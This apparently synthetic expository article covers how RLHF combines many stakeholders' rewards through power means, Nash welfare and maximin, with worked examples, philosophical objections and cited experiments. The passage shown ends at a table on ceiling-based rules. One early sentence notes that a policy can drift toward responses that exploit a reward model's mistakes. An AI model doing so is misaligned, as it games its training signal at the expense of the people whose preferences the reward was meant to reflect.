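# Hard-to-satisfy, noisy and strategic stakeholders when an AI model is trained on an egalitarian average of rewards

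## One model trained on many people's rewards

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gets much of its final behavior from people's judgments of its answers, and those people disagree. One way to train a single model for all of them is to estimate a reward for each person or group, a number for how well the model serves them, and then train the model to increase an average of these rewards. An egalitarian average gives low rewards more weight than high ones, so a model that pleases most people but fails a few gets a low score. Economists have long used such averages to rank distributions of welfare, and AI researchers have applied them to language models since at least 2022. But a person's reward can stay low for reasons other than bad service. The person may be hard to please, the estimate may be wrong, or the person's report may be false.

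The stakeholders are the people or groups whose rewards enter the training objective. The model's policy is its behavior, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, normally a language model itself, to the answers, and then adjust the model being trained, called the policy, so that high-reward responses become more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which went through these steps after a first round of training on instructions. Because the learned reward only approximates what people want, the policy can drift toward responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning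 from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model to limit this drift.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt s and two responses a₁ and a₀, it sets

P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

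The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward that one person assigns leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the 10 belongs there. This makes data easier to collect, because people do not have to give consistent absolute ratings, but it is a problem for comparing people, because how well off someone is under a policy is undefined until somebody picks a zero point. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) picks one by assuming a known baseline policy and giving it the same average reward on every scale. That convention is reasonable, but the comparisons do not support it over any other.

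### What pooling loses

A shared model has one policy, even when its stakeholders want different things. Personalizing its behavior for each user removes some of the conflict, but cannot help when everyone must share the same output, such as a statement on behalf of a group. Some rule must then turn many rewards into one objective. A developer who pools all the comparisons and fits a single reward model has implicitly adopted a rule too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a policy trained on labels from unrepresentative contractors optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, which is not the same as society's preferences.

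*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small example. Half of a population gives options A, B and C the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. B is the obvious compromise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half prefers A to B about 62% of the time and the second half about 38% of the time, which averages to 50%. The other two pairs also average to 50%. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons, without labels showing which half each came from, therefore rates all three options equally. Chance or an arbitrary tie-break may then select A or C, which gives half the population a reward of 0.

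If a developer keeps the labels, they can fit a reward for each half and see that B gives both halves 1/2, while A and C each give one half 0. But averaging the two fitted rewards produces the same tie, because the average is 1/2 for all three options. To choose B, the developer needs a rule that depends on how the rewards are distributed between the halves.

### The power mean

The power mean is a family of such rules. For positive rewards u₁ to uₙ,

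M_p(u) = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^p)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is stakeholder i's average reward under the policy, and the exponent p is at most 1. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, and its limit, the geometric mean, takes its place. Three values serve as landmarks:

- At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. This is the utilitarian rule.
- At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the product of the rewards. This is Nash social welfare.
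- As p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest reward. This is maximin.

Three invented policies for two stakeholders show the landmarks coming apart.

| Policy | Rewards | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Lowest (p → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 and 1 | **5** | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 6 and 2 | 4 | **3.46** | 2 |
| Z | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

As p falls, the winning policy changes from X to Y a little below p = 1/3, and from Y to Z at p = −1. A tiny change in p can therefore change the policy near these points, though much larger changes between them have no effect. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn of this sensitivity and propose computing a small portfolio of policies instead of one. In a health-care problem, three policies were enough to reach at least 60% of the best attainable power mean at every p from minus infinity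 to 1.

Kim and colleagues cite a result that only power means satisfy a short list of conditions. These include that raising anyone's reward counts as an improvement, that swapping rewards between stakeholders makes no difference, and that rescaling everyone's rewards by the same factor does not change how outcomes are ranked. When p is below 1, moving some reward from a better-off to a worse-off stakeholder, without reversing their order, also raises the mean. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this property as its test of fairness. How fast a stakeholder's influence on the policy grows as p falls has to be calculated separately.

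A policy's score can depend on whether the developer averages over outcomes before or after combining people's rewards. Suppose that in Zhong and colleagues' example the model flips a coin and answers A or C. Each half of the population then has an average reward of 1/2, so the power mean of those averages is the same for the coin flip as for B. If the developer instead computes the geometric mean for each outcome and then averages, the coin flip scores 0 and B scores 1/2. Fan and colleagues prefer to average last because this rejects policies that are unfair every time and fair only on average. However, they prove that even closely approximating the best policy is then intractable in general for the Nash case, whereas averaging first allows efficient solutions.

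### Why the rewards must be positive

A fractional power of a negative number is generally not a real number, and a negative power of zero is undefined. Multiplying rewards can also rank a worse outcome higher, since two stakeholders at −3 each give a product of 9, while two at 2 each give only 4. Learned rewards are often negative because their zero point is arbitrary, so anyone who wants to use a power mean has to deal with the negative values first.

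Zhong and colleagues add one constant to everybody's reward, large enough to keep all values above zero. The constant doesn't change how anyone ranks the options, but they point out that it can change which policy wins. In their example, option B is worth 1/2 to both halves of the population. If we add an option D worth 1 to the first half and 0.2 to the second, B has the higher geometric mean, 0.50 to 0.45. If we then add 1 to every reward, D has the higher geometric mean, 1.55 to 1.50. The larger the constant, the more closely any fixed power mean tracks the ordinary average, so a developer can undo much of the effect of a low p without changing p.

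Clipping, which replaces negative rewards with zero, is worse. Xiong and Singh tried it when training a language model on harmlessness and helpfulness with p = 0.5. (Their rewards represent objectives rather than people, but the mathematics is the same.) With equal weights, the clipped version ended 1.31 away from a target level of reward, while their own method ended 0.015 away. They suspect that clipping removes the training signal when a reward is negative, which is when the signal matters most.

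### The parameter under other names

Papers define the parameter differently, so "α = 0" can mean the Nash rule in one and the utilitarian rule in another. Zhong and colleagues write α for the exponent p. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) write α for 1 − p, which economists call the Atkinson parameter. It rises with aversion to inequality, from 0 (utilitarian) through 1 (Nash) to infinity (maximin). *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses the same scale but calls the parameter γ.

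A third convention comes with a different formula. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) aggregates rewards r₁ to rₙ as

(1/α) log((1/n) Σ exp(α rᵢ)),

which is utilitarian at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. It is the logarithm of a power mean with exponent α, applied to e^(rᵢ) in place of rᵢ. That explains why zero is utilitarian here: the geometric mean of the exponentials corresponds to the plain average of the rewards. Negative rewards cause no trouble, and adding one constant to everyone's rewards leaves the ranking of policies alone. Adding different constants to different people's rewards still changes it, except at α = 0.

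### Where developers have used such objectives

DeepMind ran the first substantial trial with a language model, reported in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 3,211 people in Britain and asked them, in groups of four or five, to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A model with 70 billion parameters used each group's opinions to draft 16 candidate consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how far each member would agree with each draft, given that member's own opinion, and a welfare function combined the predictions to select one draft. During training the researchers drew the function's parameter (their α, again 1 − p) at random so that the system would work across the whole range from utilitarian to maximin.

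Participants preferred their favorite of the model's drafts to their favorite of the other members' opinions 65% of the time. The statements also depended on whose views went in, since people whose opinions the researchers had silently left out agreed less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference. When Bakker and colleagues compared utilitarian, Nash and maximin selection directly, no function did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. The one clear difference was that utilitarian statements scored higher than maximin ones on minimum agreement, which is maximin's own measure. They suggest that the utilitarian choice already raised the lowest ratings. Another possible reason is that each function only chose among 16 drafts, which were probably similar because one model wrote them all from the same opinions. The null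 result is therefore weak evidence about training that pushes the policy itself toward a low-p objective.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a method that searches for a statement piece by piece as the model writes it, aiming for the best outcome for the least satisfied person. The method improved worst-case agreement over several baselines, including the Habermas Machine, which drafts whole statements and then holds a vote. The paper measures each person's agreement as the probability that a language model standing in for them assigns to the text.

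Other recent work uses the aggregate in training itself. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward a model with √(UL), the Nash rule for two parties. U measures the user's welfare, and L measures the model's own, a mixture of answer quality, length and reasoning format. They chose this rule over a sum because a zero for either side makes the whole reward zero. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) add the logarithm of each social group's reward to the usual objective, with a small constant inside the logarithm to keep it defined.

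Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki's *APPA* (2026) is the closest match to many stakeholders sharing one policy. They trained three small language models to match the survey answers of different countries and demographic groups, and compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards: the average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low rewards so far. The adaptive rule raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and in most configurations its overall score was higher than the minimum rule's. Each group's reward came from a separate model's prediction of its answers, not from ratings by its members, so the experiments don't test what happens when raters are hard to satisfy or lie.

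### Four reasons for a low reward

Outside such experiments, a low number in the data can arise in at least four ways. The first is real disadvantage, where the model serves someone badly, such as a speaker of a language it handles poorly, and a different policy would serve them much better. The second is a low ceiling, where even the best available policy would give the stakeholder a low reward, perhaps because they dislike all machine-written text. The third is estimation error, where the model serves the person well enough but a few noisy comparisons make it look otherwise. The fourth is a false report, where a stakeholder marks down answers that are actually fine in order to move the policy. Zhong and colleagues assume that false reports don't occur.

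With invented numbers, the four look like this:

| Cause | True reward | Ceiling | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disadvantage | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Low ceiling | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Estimation error | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| False report | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The power mean uses only the last column, so a low p gives the other three the same extra weight it gives the speaker of the neglected language.

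## How the exponent sets each stakeholder's influence

A short calculation gives the exact size of the extra weight that a low reward attracts. When developers train a policy to raise the power mean, each step moves the policy in the direction that raises the mean fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is a weighted sum of the directions that would raise each stakeholder's own reward. The weight on stakeholder i is the rate at which the mean rises with uᵢ:

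∂M_p/∂uᵢ = (1/n) · uᵢ^(p−1) · M_p^(1−p).

The number of stakeholders n and the mean M_p are the same for everyone, so stakeholders' weights differ only through uᵢ^(p−1). Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) derive the ratio between any two weights in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*. For equally important stakeholders i and h, the ratio is (uᵢ/u_h)^(p−1).

### What the weight does

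At p = 1 the exponent p − 1 is zero and all the weights are equal. At p = 0 each weight is 1/uᵢ, so halving someone's reward doubles their weight. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) obtains the same result from the product of rewards: the marginal value of an action is the sum of what it gives each stakeholder, divided by what that stakeholder already gets. Below zero the ratio climbs quickly. If one stakeholder has a reward of 1 and another has 4, the weights compare like this:

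| p | Weight on the reward of 1, relative to the reward of 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 |
| −1 | 16 |
| −5 | 4,096 |

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) treats this ratio as an exchange rate. At p = −1, the rule allows a small loss to the better-off stakeholder if it is at most 16 times the gain to the worse-off one. Maximin has no upper limit. Cousins (2023) points out in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* that maximin allows some transfer from a better-off to a worse-off group no matter how much of it is lost on the way.

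A finite exponent can behave like maximin, but how negative it must be depends on the number of stakeholders. A bound that Kim and colleagues use to build their portfolios implies that, with two stakeholders, the policy that is best at about p = −6.6 achieves at least 90% of the best possible score at every lower p. With 100 stakeholders, the same guarantee requires p = −44.

A large weight does not guarantee much influence, however. If no change to the policy would alter someone's reward, their weight multiplies zero. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, keep the two factors apart. They have a limited budget for human preference labels and let AI simulators supply the rest, and they score each possible question by roughly

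(expected improvement) × (fixed priority) × (current utility + ε)^(p−1),

where a person's utility is the accuracy of the labels that represent them and ε is a small positive constant. With p = −5 and double priority for a chosen group, buying human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels. A person whose labels are poor gets attention under this rule only if another question would improve them.

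### Ana and Ben

Suppose one model serves Ana and Ben, who want opposite things on every prompt. The model follows Ana on a share x of prompts and Ben on the rest. Ana's reward is a·x and Ben's is b·(1−x), so each person's reward scale, a or b, is also their maximum reward.

Moving a few more prompts to Ana raises Ana's reward at the rate a. Multiplying by Ana's weight, (a·x)^(p−1), gives a pull of a^p · x^(p−1). The scale a enters twice. A larger a makes each prompt worth more to Ana, but it also lifts Ana's reward and so reduces Ana's weight. For p below 1, the best split is where Ana's pull equals Ben's:

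a^p · x^(p−1) = b^p · (1−x)^(p−1).

Rearranging gives

x/(1−x) = (a/b)^(p/(1−p)).

With a = 4 and b = 1, the results are:

| p | Ana's share of prompts | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Maximin | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Cayci, Gupta and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Group-Fair Online Allocation in Continuous Time*, reached an equivalent formula for a different problem, dividing working time between groups that produce different amounts per hour. Maximizing output gives all the time to the most productive group, and the Nash rule divides it equally. In their simulations with two groups, an algorithm that learned the groups' productivity as it ran quickly settled on the shares the formula predicts.

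The sign of p determines who benefits from the difference in scale. When p is positive, the person with the larger scale gets more influence over the model. The extreme case is Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined being that gains so much from resources that maximizing total utility gives it everything. When p is negative, the harder-to-satisfy person, whose scale is smaller, gets more influence. Ben needs four prompts to reach the reward that Ana gets from one, so a negative p gives him more prompts. In both cases, a dishonest stakeholder can gain influence by misreporting their scale. The factors a and b drop out only at p = 0, which is one reason Zhong and colleagues favor Nash social welfare.

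As p rises toward 1, the exponent p/(1−p) grows without limit, so a stakeholder with even a slightly larger scale eventually gets everything. As p falls, the exponent never goes below −1. Someone four times as hard to satisfy as a single opponent therefore gets at most four times that opponent's share, but this protection disappears against a crowd.

### One against a hundred

Now put one stakeholder of scale m against N identical opponents of scale 1. The model follows the lone stakeholder on a share x of prompts, and on the rest it gives all the opponents what they want. The opponents' pulls add up, so the balance becomes

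x/(1−x) = (m^p / N)^(1/(1−p)).

The lone stakeholder gets half the model when m^p = N, that is, when m = N^(1/p). For N = 100:

| p | Scale m at which one person gets half | Share if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0 | Never | 1% |
| −1 | 0.01 | 9% |
| Maximin | 1 | 50% |

At p = 1, every split gives the same total if the lone stakeholder's scale is 100, and with any larger scale they get the whole model. At p = 0.5, they need a scale of 10,000 to get even half. At p = 0, they get 1/101, whatever their scale.

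When the exponent p is below zero, people whose rewards are on a smaller scale have more influence. At p = −1, someone who gets a hundredth of the usual reward from each prompt receives half of the model, as much as the other hundred people together. An ordinary lone dissenter would get 9%. With the split at half instead, the hundred lose about 41 units of reward in total and the hard-to-satisfy person gains about 0.004. The egalitarian average still rises, despite a loss of 10,000 units for each unit gained, because the lone person's reward is so close to zero.

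The last column shows an effect unrelated to being hard to satisfy. When everyone has the same scale, p = 0 gives the lone dissenter influence in proportion to their share of the group. Their influence grows as p falls, and under maximin one ordinary person counts for as much as a hundred. Some developers may want this protection for small minorities, but a low p also gives extra influence to people with small scales.

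### The veto at p = 0

One stakeholder also gains a veto once p falls to zero. Suppose 99 people have a reward of 1 and one person has 0. The power mean is 0.99 at p = 1, 0.98 at p = 0.5, 0.90 at p = 0.1, 0.37 at p = 0.01 and 0 at p = 0. For every p at or below zero, a single zero reward makes the whole mean zero. At p = 0 this is because the mean is geometric and its product contains a zero. For negative p the value is a limit, because u^p grows without bound as the reward u approaches zero. Any policy that leaves somebody at zero then loses to any policy that gives everyone a positive reward, however small.

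At p = 0, gains to other people can always make up for one person's small positive reward, but below p = 0 they sometimes cannot. If one of 100 people with rewards of 1 falls to 0.01, the geometric mean recovers once the other 99 gain about 5% each. At p = −1 no gain to the others would be enough, because the mean always stays below 100 times the lowest reward, and 100 × 0.01 = 1. But *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) notes that the geometric mean can change arbitrarily fast when rewards are small, which makes it harder to learn from data than the plain product of the same rewards.

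A veto can also leave the objective unable to rank policies, because if one stakeholder gets zero from every available policy, every policy scores zero. Developers usually prevent this by adding a small constant ε to each reward, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The constant also limits how much influence anyone can have. On rewards from 0 to 1 with the Nash rule, ε = 0.01 gives a person at zero 101 times the weight of a person at 1, and ε = 0.000001 gives them about a million times the weight. Ding and colleagues use a much larger constant, 0.5, so even at p = −5 the ratio cannot exceed 729. Readers therefore need both p and ε to work out the weight on the worst-off.

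Lyu and colleagues use a floor as well as a constant. They measure how much a set of data helps each population compared with having no data, and treat every result of zero or worse alike. This keeps the power mean defined, but the mean then doesn't increase when a population rises from far below the no-data baseline to just below it. Zhu and colleagues chose their two-party objective because it gives each party a veto. A veto is easier to defend with two parties than with thousands of raters, any one of whom might record a zero.

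### The log-exponential mean

The log-exponential mean, the formula that *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* uses in place of the power mean, gives zero no special role. It aggregates exponentials of the rewards, which are always positive, so no finite reward produces a veto. With its parameter α, the weight on stakeholder i is

exp(α rᵢ) / Σ exp(α rⱼ),

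so the ratio between two weights depends on the difference between the rewards, where the power mean's depends on their quotient.

For rewards of 1 and 4 again, with α = −1, the log-exponential mean gives the lower reward about 20 times the weight of the higher one. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves that ratio unchanged but lowers the power mean's ratio at p = −1 from 16 to 1.06. Multiplying the original rewards by 10 instead leaves the power mean's ratio at 16 but raises the log-exponential mean's to about ten trillion. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the choice of policy as multiplying α by 10, so a value of α means little until the developer has fixed the unit of reward.

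With α = −1 and scales of 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, Ana gets 48% of the prompts. If the developer records the same rewards on scales of 40 and 10, her share falls to 23%, whereas the power mean gives the same shares in both cases. Reward models fitted to comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, so it is an advantage that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards leaves the shares unchanged, but this doesn't determine how one person's scale compares with another's.

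The adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues is a version of this formula with a separate coefficient for each group. With their settings, if one group's running average of past rewards is 0.1 lower than another's, its coefficient is about 2.7 times as large. A group's influence on an update also depends on its current reward, and they acknowledge that groups with larger coefficients do not always receive more weight.

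### How far the example carries

The Ana and Ben formula assumes that each additional prompt adds the same amount of reward. If returns diminish, so that rewards are a·√x and b·√(1−x), Ana's share of prompts at p = 1 falls from 100% to 94%. Her share under maximin also falls, from 20% to 6%, because Ben needs many more prompts to match her reward. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the utility monster's share at p = 1 and increase the hard-to-satisfy stakeholder's share under maximin. The larger share still switches from Ben to Ana as p rises past 0.

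That switch depends on where zero lies. In the example, Ana gets nothing from a prompt answered Ben's way, and Ben gets nothing from one answered hers. If both instead start from a reward of 1, perhaps because any fluent answer has some value, Ana's share at p = 0 rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the even split moves to p = −1. Scale has no effect under the Nash rule only when rewards are measured from the right zero.

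The example also averages each person's reward over all prompts before combining the two averages. Kim and colleagues consider this order suitable when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate, and the reverse order suitable when a single run matters most. Combining the rewards prompt by prompt first changes the result here, because either Ana or Ben gets nothing on each prompt. Every split then scores zero when p is 0 or below, and Ana gets the whole model at any p above 0. The log-exponential mean, applied prompt by prompt, also gives Ana everything at any finite α. A compromise answer can prevent this. At p = 0.5, an answer worth 2 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben scores 1.125, while the answer Ana likes best scores 1. Srewa and colleagues combine rewards response by response, so in training like theirs the effect of the aggregation rule depends heavily on whether the model ever produces compromise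 answers.

Finally, Ana and Ben are in total conflict, so any gain for one has to come out of the other's share. Real stakeholders are rarely so opposed. Lyu and colleagues chose one set of symptom signals for estimating current COVID-19 levels in 43 American states, with a separate model fitted for each state. Changing the exponent improved performance in the least-served states by up to 40% with little change in the average. When interests overlap this much, giving the worst-off more weight takes little from the others.

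## Stakeholders who are hard to satisfy

When an honest stakeholder's maximum possible reward is low, an objective with a low p keeps shifting the model toward them, even when there is almost nothing left to gain.

Suppose Ben's reward levels off as the model answers more prompts his way. If the model answers a share t of prompts his way, Ben's reward is 2.5(1 − e^(−5t)) and Ana's is 10(1 − t). Ben's maximum reward is 2.48, when he gets every prompt. The first quarter of the prompts gives him 1.78, the second adds 0.51, the third 0.15 and the last 0.04. Each quarter lowers Ana's reward by 2.5.

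| p | Ben's share of prompts | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 9.55 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 30% | 6.99 | 1.94 |
| −1 | 43% | 5.73 | 2.20 |
| −5 | 62% | 3.84 | 2.39 |
| Maximin | 76% | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Between p = −1 and maximin, Ben gains 0.24 and Ana loses 3.29, so she loses about 14 units for each unit he gains. At the maximin end of that range, she loses 35 units for each unit he gains. The shift toward Ben stops there only because Ana's reward has fallen to the level of his. If any fluent answer were worth at least 3 to her, her reward could never fall that far, and maximin would give Ben every prompt. If there were a hundred people with Ana's tastes instead of one, the maximin split would be the same, but the total loss would be a hundred times larger.

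### Arrow's and Harsanyi's objections

Economists raised this problem soon after the philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, argues that people choosing their society's rules without knowing their place in it would allow only inequalities that help the least advantaged. Rawls calls this the difference principle.

Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, pointed out that under maximin any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, as long as the loser does not end up below the worst-off. In his example, maximin apparently requires medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty.

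John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) gives two more examples in which the difference principle favors the person who would gain least. In the first, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. In the second, it requires a society to spend a surplus on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces, rather than on teaching mathematics to an exceptionally gifted student.

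Harsanyi notes that Rawls prefers a refined version when a precise rule is needed. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off person, the refined rule compares the second-worst-off, and so on. This helps when Ben is exactly at his ceiling, because the model can then raise Ana's reward. But a gain of 0.0001 for Ben still outranks any loss to Ana that leaves her above him.

### Rawls's replies

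Rawls raises a version of the objection himself. He writes that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He mainly answers that such choices do not arise in real societies. Equal liberties and fair opportunity restrict the options, and the larger rewards of the better-off presumably pay for training or organization that benefits everyone.

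Arrow thought it clearly false that everyone's satisfaction rises together, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on the rich at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and the sum of utilities would recommend the same policies, so Rawls's distinction between them would no longer matter.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also separated maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In a passage of the article that Harsanyi quotes, Rawls answers the medical and educational examples by calling maximin "a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi replied that the examples are easy to enlarge, since a country must decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit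 most or to hundreds of thousands who are hopelessly ill. He asked at what number of people one moral principle could replace another.

Harsanyi's reply is strong against maximin applied to satisfaction, but Rawls did not measure disadvantage by satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that the difference principle covers inequalities in income, wealth, powers and positions. A person with an ordinary income who dislikes every answer a chatbot gives is not among Rawls's least advantaged. An AI developer who applies maximin to rewards is therefore open to Arrow's objection and cannot use Rawls's best defense against it.

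The other defense, that helping the worst-off rarely makes others much worse off, can be tested experimentally. Arrow's reply to it affects how the results should be interpreted. If every group improves together, an experiment provides little evidence about how much others lose when a model is trained to serve someone whose reward can never be high.

### Training on the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought maximin into RLHF. The method first sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise only that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model.

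In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so neither group had to give up much.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating users from three pairs of groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The next table shows how often GPT-4, applying each group's preferences, chose each trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B.

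| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

Maximin did better for both groups in every pair. But the maximin models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison, and most of the differences there are only one to three percentage points. With 50 test prompts, gaps that small could easily be chance. The results do show that pooling can fail a minority badly. But no group was hard to satisfy, so they don't show how much is lost by using maximin when one is.

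In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal without separate reward models. Their algorithm measures each group's loss, meaning how badly the policy's probabilities predict that group's choices, and gives more weight to groups with high losses. After each sampled comparison, it multiplies the weight of the group that comparison came from by an exponential of the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

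The losses therefore accumulate. Suppose one group's loss stays 0.2 above another's because its members are harder to predict. With a step size of 0.01, the harder group's weight relative to the other's grows about sevenfold in 1,000 updates and 22,000-fold in 5,000. If the gap never closes, nearly all the training eventually goes to the harder group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved the worst group's results and narrowed the gap between groups. But they told the model which group each question came from, so it could give different groups different answers, which removes much of the conflict that a shared output would create.

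### Average, minimum and adaptive weights

APPA, published in April 2026, gives the most direct comparison of aggregation rules. Srewa and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B two tasks on each of two sets of opinion surveys: predicting how each question's answers would be distributed, and ranking the possible answers from most to least popular. The prompt asked about "a typical group", so a single output had to serve every country in one set, or every American demographic group in the other.

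Each cell below gives the average score across groups in the ranking task, followed by the lowest group's score. A perfect score is 1.

| Data and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
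| US groups, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The minimum rule produced a higher lowest score than the average rule in all six rows. In the second row, it added only 0.014 to the lowest score while the average fell by 0.075. The adaptive rule beat both alternatives on both measures, so this apparent example of the trade Arrow described was avoidable. Llama's lowest country score was 0.450 before reinforcement learning, higher than after training on the minimum. Concentrating on one group at a time seems to have been an inefficient way to learn.

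The minimum rule beat the adaptive rule in some cases. On the American data, its lowest score was higher by 0.009 for Llama and 0.007 for Qwen. In the prediction task on the same data, it also gave Qwen a higher average (0.823 against 0.780). Srewa and colleagues suggest that a model as small as Qwen may respond too weakly to the training signal for adaptive weights to help. But when Gemma and Llama predicted the countries' answers, the minimum rule's lowest scores were slightly below the average rule's (0.808 against 0.812 for Gemma, and 0.801 against 0.802 for Llama). Without error bars, differences this small may not be meaningful.

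The adaptive rule limits the build-up of weight in two ways. It uses a moving average of past rewards, so the ratio of two groups' coefficients levels off if the gap between the groups persists. It also switches to plain averaging once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. But a group whose rewards can't rise far can prevent that switch. If two groups have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the fairness index that controls the switch is about 0.985, just below the threshold of 0.99.

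No rule got the lowest-scoring American group above 0.32 in the ranking task. Perhaps no model could have scored much higher for that group, or perhaps its preferences conflicted with everyone else's. Training a model for that group alone would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Measuring from each person's ceiling

A developer who knows the ceilings can compare people by what they are missing, instead of by what they have. Return to the simpler case in which rewards don't level off, and let Ana's reward be x and Ben's 0.4(1 − x), where x is Ana's share of the prompts. Ana's ceiling is 1 and Ben's is 0.4. Three rules then give three splits:

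- Maximin equalizes the rewards. Setting x = 0.4(1 − x) gives x = 0.29, so Ben gets 71% of the prompts.
- Minimizing the largest shortfall equalizes what each person is missing. Ana's shortfall is 1 − x and Ben's is 0.4x, so x = 0.71 and Ben gets 29%.
- Equalizing the fraction of the ceiling that each person attains means setting x = 1 − x, so Ben gets 50%.

| Rule | Ben's share | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
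|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 71% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 29% | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Equal fraction of ceiling | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

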